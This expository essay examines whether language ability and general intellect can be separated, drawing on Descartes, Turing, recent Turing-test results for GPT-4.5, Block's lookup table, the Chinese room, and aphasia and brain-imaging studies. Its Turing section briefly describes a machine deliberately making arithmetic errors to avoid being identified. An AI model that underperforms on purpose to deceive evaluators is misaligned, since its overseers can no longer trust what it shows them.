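# Language Ability and General Intellect: Whether They Can Be Separated, and How to Judge Language Models

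## What it means to separate language from intellect

Language ability is the capacity to produce and understand sentences. General intellect is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many unrelated subjects, including new ones. The two occur together in nearly every adult, and people often judge someone's intellect by listening to them talk. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether the two must occur together. The question became practical when computer programs called language models began to converse well on any subject, because anyone who wants to know whether such a program thinks has to decide how much its conversation should count as evidence.

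In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that relies on conversation in this way. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, probing their knowledge and reasoning, and tries to tell which is which. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) warns against inferring that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. People made that inference even about Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. The paper calls the inference a fallacy, but this takes a side, because if wide-ranging conversation does require intellect, the inference is sound and Eliza's users went wrong only in mistaking its tricks for such conversation.

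### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers rather than on hand-written rules. Developers first train it on text, mostly from the web. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using examples of good answers and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that gains in ability increasingly come from refinements after the initial training. So a current model's success on a hard problem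 does not by itself show what a system can learn from predicting text alone.

### General intellect and its measurement

A much-cited definition describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience, but not mere book learning or skill at taking tests. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* (Warne, Golightly and Black, 2022) states that experts on intelligence widely, though not unanimously, accept this definition.

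Psychologists measure general intellect with verbal and nonverbal tests. A vocabulary test is verbal. Raven's Progressive Matrices is nonverbal and requires the test-taker to work out the rule behind a set of abstract patterns. Another common nonverbal task is to copy a flat design with blocks. Psychologists have wanted to measure intellect apart from language for about a century. Pothos and Widdows (2025) recount in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that the US Army screened recruits in the First World War with a verbal test called Alpha and a nonverbal one called Beta, which was for men who did not speak English, among others. The designers of later wordless tests hoped to be fair to people of different cultures. They assumed that verbal ability comes largely from schooling and so should not count.

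People who do well on one of the two kinds of test nevertheless tend to do well on the other. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that this holds for all cognitive tests, however different they look. Someone who does better than average on one will probably do better than average on the rest. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies and found this pattern in every one, along with a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences between people. *Investigation of the Factor Structure of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* (Canivez and Watkins, 2010) gives figures for a standard adult test, based on 2,200 people aged 16 to 90. Correlations between the test's four broad parts (verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed) ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, where 0 means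 no relation and 1 a perfect one. The general factor accounted for 42.9% of the variation in scores, and abilities specific to the verbal part added only 8.0%.

Nobody knows why the scores correlate. One general capacity may underlie them all, but Deary and colleagues also mention a theory by Godfrey Thomson in which the same correlations could arise without one. Either way, a correlation describes how abilities vary across a population, and it leaves open whether one ability could exist without the other. Arm length and leg length also correlate, yet a person can lose an arm and keep both legs. The verbal tests also mainly measure things other than fluency, such as range of vocabulary, because almost every adult can put together a sentence in their native language and test designers need tasks on which people differ.

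### Getting the form right and getting the sense right

Mahowald and colleagues divide language ability into formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical patterns of a language. An English speaker who has it knows that *blick* could be an English word and *bnick* could not, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done, such as making a request, explaining a fault or flattering an employer. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language: reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and understanding other people.

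A speaker can fail at language or intellect alone. "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep" breaks a rule of agreement, but listeners still understand it. "Arthur doesn't own a dog, and the dog is brown" is grammatical. It joins two sentences that Mahowald and colleagues use to illustrate a machine's mistake, and a listener has to keep track of which dogs exist to notice what is wrong.

Both formal and functional competence involve meaning. Formal competence includes knowing what words mean and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, while functional competence includes general knowledge about the things the words refer to. A speaker with only formal competence could therefore understand the difference between "the dog bit Arthur" and "Arthur bit the dog", but might not know which was more likely.

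These definitions narrow the dispute. Functional competence includes reasoning and social understanding by definition, so it makes little sense to ask whether anyone could have all of it without intellect. At the other extreme, few people would credit a program with intellect merely because its sentences were grammatical. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote grammatical sentences such as "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The hard case lies between the two, in conversation that is fluent, relevant and open to any subject. The question is whether formal competence could produce such conversation, given an enormous store of remembered text, or whether the speaker would have to reason.

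### Dissociation and double dissociation

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is present and another is absent or impaired. For example, a man with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run. His case shows that running requires something that walking does not, but it gives no reason to think that someone could run without being able to walk. The explanation is simply that running is harder on the knee.

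A double dissociation is a pair of cases in which each has an ability that the other lacks. Some blind people hear well and some deaf people see well, so neither sense depends on the other. This can't be explained by one sense simply being harder than the other, because hearing can't be both harder and easier than seeing. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, reason in the same way about patients. In the textbook example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to one region of the brain impairs speaking and damage to another impairs understanding speech, so clinicians infer that the two regions work somewhat independently.

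Researchers disagree about how much more they can infer from a double dissociation. A 2026 paper, *Systemic neuropsychology*, cites earlier work showing that double dissociations can arise in artificial neural networks that have no sharply separate components. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that each ability can occur without the other, but weaker evidence about how the system is built. This caution applies to brains and at least as much to language models, which are themselves neural networks.

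### Two claims that people confuse

The claim that language and thought are separate can mean that intellect does not need language, or that fluent language does not need intellect. Each of these could be true or false regardless of the other. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) defends both, using different evidence for each. The table shows what kind of case would establish each claim.

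| | Intellect present | Intellect absent or much reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Language present | Most adults. They are consistent with both claims and with the denial of both. | A case here would show that fluent language does not need intellect. Candidates: some people with intellectual disabilities who speak well; perhaps some language models. |
| Language absent or much reduced | A case here would show that intellect does not need language. Candidates: people who have lost language through brain damage and can still do mathematics; some animals. | A pocket calculator that only adds, for instance. It is consistent with both claims and with the denial of both. |

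Suppose a stroke destroys a woman's ability to speak and to understand speech, but she still wins at chess. She has intellect without language. Her case does not show whether anyone could converse well on any subject without the abilities she kept, so it is not evidence that a fluent machine may be thoughtless. Likewise, a man who chats fluently but cannot plan a shopping trip is not evidence that planning would survive the loss of language.

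Real cases rarely fit a cell exactly. Fedorenko and colleagues give several examples of language without matching thought: people with genetic conditions such as Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, people with schizophrenia, and some people with brain damage. All of them have impaired reasoning, but they can still reason. Such cases could show that language survives a large loss of intellect, but hardly that it needs no intellect at all, which is the stronger claim people sometimes make about machines.

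"Need" is also ambiguous. According to some of the theories that Fedorenko and colleagues survey, language plays a role only while the mind is developing, and according to others, adults continue to think with it. The chess player had used language for decades before her stroke, so her case shows that an adult's intellect can work without language, but not whether it could have developed without it. Likewise, a professor whose reasoning fails late in life may still speak fluently, but he learned to do so while his reasoning was intact, so his case leaves open whether fluency can develop without reasoning.

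### Three questions and four views

It also matters which beings the question is about. Are language and intellect separate in people? Could they be separate in any system at all? Are they separate in current language models?

An answer to one of these questions carries over to the others only in part. A single clear case, human or machine, would prove that separation is possible, but failing to find a human case would be much weaker evidence that it is impossible, since evolution and childhood may link abilities that an engineer could build separately. Even a firm finding about people would not settle how models work. Mahowald and colleagues draw on the human brain to suggest that a model that uses language as people do may need separate machinery for form and function, but they grant that systems with different designs can in principle behave alike.

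A language model's abilities are also distinct from its internal organisation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied the organisation in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* by looking for the small sub-networks responsible for particular formal and functional tasks. A model with one part for grammar and another for reasoning still has both abilities, so finding separate parts would not show that a model is fluent but unable to think.

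Four views dominate the argument:

- Open-ended conversation requires general intellect, because nobody and nothing could keep talking sense on every subject without being able to reason about every subject.
- Language and thought are separate faculties, each with machinery of its own, so that fluency alone is poor evidence of thought.
- Much of intelligence cannot be put into words, so a system could master everything people say and write and still lack a large part of what they can do.
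- Learning language builds general intellect, because a learner who comes to use language well picks up general abilities of reasoning on the way.

Someone can hold more than one of these four views. A person who thinks that conversation requires intellect can also think that learning language supplies it, and that a carpenter knows things no manual contains. The views conflict most over whether fluent, open-ended conversation is possible with little or no intellect behind it. It is at least possible if language and thought are separate faculties, but not if conversation requires intellect.

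## The view that open-ended conversation requires general intellect

René Descartes gave an early version of this argument in the *Discourse on Method* (1637). He claimed that two signs would distinguish people from machines that looked and moved like them. First, a machine might speak, and even cry out in pain when touched in a certain place, but he did not believe it could arrange words in different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. Second, a machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from understanding.

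Descartes gave the same argument for both signs. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. A machine without reason would therefore need as many arrangements as there are situations, and he thought it impossible in practice to fit enough of them into one machine. Such a machine would soon fail in conversation, because there is no limit to what a person might say next.

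The argument does not depend on Descartes's picture of machinery. Anyone who talks freely for long enough will hear sentences nobody has said before. Suppose a friend asks whether a grand piano would go up her spiral staircase, and then whether her late father would have minded her selling it. A sensible answer to the first question depends on sizes and angles, and one to the second depends on what people care about. Knowing English grammar is not enough to answer either. A speaker who can give sensible answers on any subject must be able to reason about any subject, and that ability is general intellect.

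Descartes thought that speaking takes very little reason, so he concluded that animals have none because they don't speak. The argument from conversation does not need this conclusion, because a creature might reason well without having words.

### Why Turing chose conversation

Three centuries later, Alan Turing proposed much the same test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), but he expected a machine to pass it. He began with a game in which a man and a woman type answers to an interrogator who cannot see them, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine.

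Typed conversation appealed to Turing because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities". He did not want to mark a machine down for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator could also ask about almost any field. In Turing's examples, an imaginary witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes half a minute to add two numbers, getting the sum wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but he explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would expose it.

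The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners already use an oral examination, the viva voce, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. He imagined an examiner questioning a poet whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a candidate who has only memorised answers soon runs out of them.

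Turing also appealed to consistency. Nobody can feel another person's thoughts, and rather than argue about whether other people have any, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Someone who doesn't extend this convention to a machine that talks equally well needs to give a reason. Turing did not claim that passing the test amounts to thinking, because he considered the question whether machines think too meaningless to discuss. He also granted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed the test. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

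### The test that GPT-4.5 passed

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes games played by 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Jones and Bergen released the first results in March 2025. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator exchanged messages on a split screen with one person and one machine for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the person half the time.

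The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Other models got only a short prompt with some background information and the goal of passing for human. They included Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot, as a further control. They later ran a second set of games that lasted fifteen minutes, with 205 new participants, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

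| Machine | Taken for the person, 5 minutes | Taken for the person, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| Eliza | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Eliza's low scores matter because careless guessing would have given every machine about 50%. Interrogators could tell Eliza from a person most of the time, but they could not tell GPT-4.5 with its persona from a person, and chose it more often than the real one. GPT-4.5 with its persona easily beat the mark in Turing's prediction, which was correct identification in no more than 70% of games. So did GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona. But Eliza missed that mark by only seven points, so the mark was not demanding. Some interrogators chose Eliza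 because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

These conversations probably didn't require much intellect. The median five-minute conversation had eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation, and ignorance was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without making it any better at reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is.

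Jones and Bergen do not accept that the models won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that a witness can lose through a superficial slip, but to win half the time it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. The longer games give this argument some support, since the models still did well over a median of 22 messages. However, the interrogators were members of the public with no practice and no reward for judging correctly.

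Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Descartes's argument is much stronger for aggressive probing, such as the questioning in a viva. A friendly conversation about someone's weekend may need little more than a good stock of things people say about weekends.

### The case that current models have general intelligence

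The fullest recent case that language models have general intellect is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February by a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a data scientist. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's account of the comment for the University of California, they require breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either.

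They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues place leading models in the first two tiers and do not require the third, since nearly all people would fail it. Conversation is therefore only the first part of their case. They accept that no single test is decisive and rely on accumulated evidence, as people do when they judge one another without direct access to each other's minds.

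The argument from a model's varied successes to general intellect is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a particular rash, fever and cough infers measles because measles would explain all three better than three separate illnesses would. A model might pass one examination because its training text contained the answers, and another because the questions had a predictable format. Such separate explanations become less convincing as the model succeeds in unrelated subjects and on new problems, while a general ability to solve problems would explain all the successes.

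The expert tier matters most to this inference. Olympiad organisers write new problems for each contest, so a model cannot win a gold medal just by recalling stored answers, although some problems may resemble older ones.

An older doubt is whether a computer can be original. Turing quotes Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". A model that solves an olympiad problem relies on methods that people discovered, but mathematicians also build on earlier work. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

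Success at this level is better evidence that models have intellect than that conversation requires it. The fact that a model has both abilities, as most adults do, doesn't establish whether one requires the other. Developers also train models specifically on hard problems, so their mathematical skill may not be what makes them good at conversation. However, because of these successes, people can no longer simply cite the best language models as proof that fluent, wide-ranging conversation is possible without intellect.

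### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) proposes an imaginary counterexample of this kind. Suppose that programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour, keep those in which one side talks like a sensible person, and store them in a machine. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends the next line, until the hour is up.

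This machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, but it only searches a list, and Block judged that it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Any intelligence its answers show belongs to the programmers. He concluded that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because intelligence depends partly on the processing that produces the behaviour. He called this view psychologism.

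Block's machine has a separate arrangement for every situation. Descartes thought such a machine impractical, and the usual reply to Block is that Descartes was right. Suppose, very conservatively, that a judge can choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn. A table covering four turns then needs about a trillion entries. A table covering thirty turns needs 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no real machine can hold a long open-ended conversation this way.

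The same arithmetic applies to language models. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, too few to store even the four-turn table, yet it passed for human in conversations several times as long. It must therefore compute its replies from something far more compact than a list of conversations. Such compression relies on regularities. For example, a program that has to store the product of every pair of numbers up to a million can save a great deal of space by learning to multiply. Defenders of the view expect something similar in conversation. They think that when any subject may come up, the most compact way to produce sensible replies is to represent how things work and reason from that.

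This makes reasoning more likely but doesn't prove it. Eliza is also tiny compared with any table, and it relies on a handful of tricks. A much larger program might combine millions of partial patterns and converse fairly well with little reasoning. To find out whether a particular model works this way, researchers have to test it on unfamiliar problems or examine its workings.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, considers the size of the table irrelevant. In the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous about the *Nature* comment, he argues that the table's point is conceptual. It shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, and leaves open how small such a system can be. Maudlin adds that language models show it need not be larger than the visible universe. This follows only if language models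 are unintelligent, which is disputed.

His conceptual point defeats the version of the view on which sensible conversation logically guarantees intellect. It does much less to weaken the claim that conversation is good evidence of intellect. Footprints in the snow are good evidence that someone walked past, even though an empty pair of boots on a stick could in principle have made them.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but rejects his explanation. He attributes the lack to the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, whatever happens inside it. That behaviour might fall short, for example, when someone asks about this morning's news. A table completed last year can include a plausible way to evade the question, but it cannot keep up with events unless its programmers keep rewriting it.

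### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment avoids the problem of size, because its program can be as compact and ingenious as anyone likes. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he produces answers by following the rules for matching and rearranging the symbols. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running the right program, because a computer, as a computer, has nothing that the man lacks.

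The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and notes. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would now hold two systems that do not share information. If someone asked him in Chinese for his favourite food, the memorised rules might produce the answer "dumplings", even though the man prefers cheese and did not understand the question.

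That exchange has never been settled, but it matters less here because Searle's target was understanding, whereas general intellect is a matter of what a system can do. Suppose a mathematician passes a new problem into the room and gets back a correct proof. The man inside may not understand the proof, and perhaps nothing in the room does, but the room as a whole has solved the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a position called weak AI, which holds that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. This is hard to apply to a proof, which is equally valid whoever or whatever produced it. If Searle is right, a machine could converse on every subject without understanding anything, but it would still need some way to work out the answers.

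### Objections to the *Nature* comment

Maudlin also challenges the appeal to fairness that Chen and colleagues share with Turing. They hold that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines in the same way. Maudlin replies that people also know that the other person has a human brain and is not secretly using a phone. He compares this with a shopper who can normally tell from a quick look that an apple grew on a tree, but who needs more evidence after learning that many people have spent years making imitation apples. Engineers likewise built language models to produce text like ours, so humanlike text is weaker evidence of intellect when it comes from a model.

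This is a good objection to relying on conversation, particularly the sociable kind in the Turing test games, but it has less force against the olympiad results. A model can easily imitate a mathematician's style, but it can't imitate a correct solution to a new problem without producing one.

Other philosophers in the Daily Nous discussion question the definition of general intelligence. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define it by the tasks that humans can do, but then reject control of a body as a requirement because they consider it biased towards humans. Will Conner argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues concede that models do not set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thinks this is too hasty, and wants an argument that general intelligence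 does not require agency.

Elisa Freschi objects that models need vastly more text than a child hears. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two masters do play equally well, but the slower one is worse at learning chess, and most definitions of general intellect include learning. The reply therefore implicitly concedes that models may be weaker in one part of general intellect.

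The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question. It accuses Chen and colleagues of slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that people often use for superintelligence and associate with science-fiction robots. It also argues that human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. The correlations between people's test scores show that these abilities go together to some degree in humans, but not that they do in a machine, which might prove theorems and still be unable to plan a week's meals. Descartes's second sign was this kind of unevenness. Chen and colleagues can answer that people are uneven too, and some of their allies add that sceptics name a new failing whenever a model overcomes the last one. But "almost all cognitive tasks" is a demanding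 standard, and a list of successes cannot show that a system meets it unless someone has also looked for tasks the system fails.

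## The view that language and thought are separate faculties

The argument from conversation rests on the assumption that whatever keeps a conversation sensible also does the thinking. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), once expected to find a similar overlap in the brain. In Scientific American's *You Don't Need Words to Think*, she recalls searching for a region that handles nested structure, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences, and that might serve other complex thought too. She didn't find one, because the regions that dealt with sentences were different from those that dealt with mathematics or music. She now argues that people have one system for language and several others for thinking.

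On this view, speaking turns a thought into words and listening turns words back into a thought, but the thinking happens elsewhere. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication. Their opponents hold that people think in language. Researchers can test this claim, because if it is true, the brain areas that handle language should be active whenever people think, and people who lose their language should also lose the ability to think. The weaker claims that only certain kinds of thought happen in language, or that language only makes thinking faster or more accurate, are harder to refute.

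Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from the structure of languages that language serves communication. In 37 languages, related words, such as "five" and "apples" in "Lana ate five apples", stand closer together than they do in scrambled versions of the same sentences. Common words also tend to be short. Both features save speakers and listeners effort. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long cited ambiguity as evidence that language serves thought, because ambiguous signals communicate poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words when context makes the meaning clear, and that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us. Watumull replies in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language, like art, is not for anything, and that it creates thoughts rather than expressing them.

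This dispute matters less than it seems, because a tool made for one purpose can serve another, as when people open paint tins with coins. Even if language is superbly adapted to communication, people could still think in it. The stronger evidence comes from brain scans and patients.

### Scanning people while they reason

Logic is a good test of the view because logical arguments, like sentences, combine simple parts into larger structures. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned 29 healthy adults and tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

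The researchers used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen where brain cells are working harder. Because the whole brain is always active, they measured the difference in signal, called a contrast, between two conditions that differ in one respect. Each volunteer first read sentences and strings of made-up words. The areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that responded more to the sentences counted as that person's language network. These areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and they are active when people understand sentences and when they produce them.

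Kean and colleagues then gave the volunteers three kinds of problem. In the rule-induction task, the volunteers had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. For example, 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7 and 8, 4, 2 becomes 2, 4, 8, 4, 2 if the rule is to write the list backwards and then forwards without repeating the middle number. After eight problems the researchers revealed the rule, and the volunteers applied it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages isolates the work of discovering the rule.

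In the syllogism task, volunteers judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. In one easy problem (a form called modus ponens), the statements are that a block isn't yellow if it is large, and that it is large. The conclusion is that it isn't yellow. The harder version (modus tollens) has the same first statement, but the second is that the block is yellow, and the conclusion is that it isn't large. The two take about the same amount of reading, but the harder one takes more thought. Half of the problems used made-up words, such as "If the tep is ag".

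In the matrix task, volunteers saw four geometric patterns and picked the one that did not fit. People could solve the easy sets by eye, but the hard sets required reasoning.

| Task | Volunteers | Contrast | Difference in the language network's signal (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 29 | Sentences minus made-up words | 1.55 |
| Rule induction | 17 | Finding a rule minus applying one | 0.26 |
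| Syllogisms | 23 | Hard minus easy | −0.04 |
| Matrices | 17 | Hard minus easy | 0.15 |

The differences for syllogisms and matrices were small enough to be chance. The difference for induction was probably real, since chance would produce one that large only about 2% of the time. But it was only a sixth of the difference for reading, and the network responded no more while people searched for rules than it did to made-up words. In MIT News' *What is language for?*, Fedorenko describes the language system as "basically silent" during all sorts of thinking, which is slightly too strong for induction.

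The small response could mean that the language network helps to find rules, or that people put a rule into words once they have an idea of it. Scans alone can't show which. Fedorenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pictures of events activated the language network, even though people with aphasia understood such pictures as well as other people did. A brain area can therefore be active during a task that doesn't require it.

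Comparing hard problems with easy ones can also miss reasoning that both require. If the language network did the same amount of reasoning for easy and hard syllogisms, subtracting one response from the other would cancel it out. The network responded strongly to both kinds, as it would to any sentences. So the result shows that the network does no extra work when deduction gets harder, which is a slightly weaker claim than that it plays no part in deduction. This doubt applies less to the matrices, because their easy version needed hardly any reasoning.

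Induction and matrix problems instead activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that responds to many kinds of difficult task. Damage to this network lowers people's ability to solve new problems. Surprisingly, syllogisms did not activate it and drew on other frontal and parietal areas, which suggests that thought is not a single faculty either.

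### Two men who lost language and kept logic

The two patients, S.A. and G.S., had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They had great difficulty telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". They did the rule-induction task on paper and a version of the matrix task in which they chose a missing pattern from five options.

| | S.A., aged 78 | G.S., aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
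| Understanding sentences | At or near chance | At or near chance |
| Hidden rules found | 19 of 25 | 39 of 40 |
| Matrices solved | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Matrix score compared with people of the same age | Roughly the top 1% | Roughly the top 4% |

Neither man differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age in finding rules. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they could also communicate the rules without words, using gestures or a sketch, and one of G.S.'s drawings showed the rule "reverse the numbers".

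Two patients are very few, but anyone who claims that nobody can reason logically without grammar still has to explain how these two men did it. Kean and colleagues wanted patients with profound impairments, even though they are rare, because someone with milder aphasia might be reasoning with the language that remains. Two cases can't show how often reasoning survives, or whether all its forms survive intact. The syllogism tests were useless for these patients because syllogisms consist of sentences, and the researchers had no wordless test of deduction alone.

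Both men also lost their language in their forties, so their cases don't show whether reasoning can develop without it, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge. Some evidence comes from deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language, and who may spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of cause and effect, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. A child without language also misses most of what other people could have taught her, so it's hard to tell whether a delay comes from the lack of language itself or from the lack of that teaching.

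### Patients who lost both

Other studies of aphasia suggest that language and reasoning are connected. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared left-hemisphere stroke patients with and without aphasia on tests that require no speech. On a test of putting pictures in order to tell a story, the 37 patients with aphasia scored 35% on average, and the 23 without it scored 61%. On a test of matching faces, which involves little reasoning, the two groups scored 81% and 84%.

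A larger group of 81 patients did a card-sorting test. They had to work out the sorting rule from being told only whether each card was in the right place, and the rule changed without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 rules, compared with 4.4 for those without. Their scores correlated with how well they understood speech, but not significantly with how fluently they spoke. The seven patients whose aphasia most impaired comprehension completed at most one rule. An earlier study by Baldo's group, which *Inner Speech* summarises, found a similar deficit among 107 stroke patients on a version of Raven's matrices, particularly on puzzles about relations.

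Kean and colleagues reply that areas for language and for reasoning lie close together, and that stroke damage follows blood vessels rather than the boundaries between these areas. A large stroke will often damage both, so language and reasoning will tend to fail together even if neither depends on the other. In the picture-ordering study, the damaged area was on average more than four times as large in patients with aphasia as in those without. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but adjusting for the size of the damage doesn't remove the effect of its location. They also grant that the two systems might be distinct but overlapping.

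Baldo and colleagues have a reply of their own, which concerns the choice of patients. The people in the famous case studies mostly have trouble with grammar but still understand single words, and perhaps still talk to themselves silently. The better test, they argue, is someone with severe Wernicke's aphasia, who can neither understand speech nor produce meaningful sentences. They searched their records for such a patient who reasoned normally and found none. (One did score 70% on the picture-ordering test. That is above the average for patients without aphasia, although Baldo and colleagues class it as moderately impaired.)

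This objection also applies to S.A. and G.S., because Kean and colleagues classify both as severely agrammatic, meaning their grammar is badly impaired. Baldo and colleagues already accept that reasoning can survive without grammar, but it is less certain that it can survive without words. Mahowald and colleagues point to people with global aphasia, who keep only a small set of words and can still play chess and do arithmetic. Those cases are strong evidence against the claim that all thought needs language, but neither task is the same as sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing.

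A woman known as Chelsea was born deaf, grew up in a rural area without hearing aids or schooling, and first encountered language at 32. She learnt many words but very little grammar. Baldo and colleagues report that she did well at block designs and jigsaw puzzles. On a children's version of Raven's matrices, she solved all the items that required completing a visual pattern but only 20% of those that required reasoning about relations. She had no stroke and her brain scans were normal, so nearby brain damage can't explain her difficulty with relations. Missing school might explain some of it, although her parents also had little schooling and scored in the normal range. Her case suggests that language, or what people learn through it, helps reasoning to develop. This is compatible with the finding that adults can reason after losing language.

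### Keeping the inner voice busy

Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy people for a few minutes. In a typical experiment, someone repeats a syllable aloud while doing another task. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan review these studies in *Verbal interference paradigms* and explain that if people do worse at the other task while repeating the syllable, this is evidence that the task involves language.

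Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and Russian speakers are better at telling two blues apart when the words for them differ. According to *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language*, this advantage disappears under verbal interference. That suggests the words help during the task itself, and have not simply trained speakers' perception over the years. Lupyan (2009) found that verbal interference made healthy people sort things somewhat like patients with aphasia. They became worse at grouping by a perceptual feature, such as colour or size, but could still group things that belong together in a situation. A visual and spatial distraction did not have this effect.

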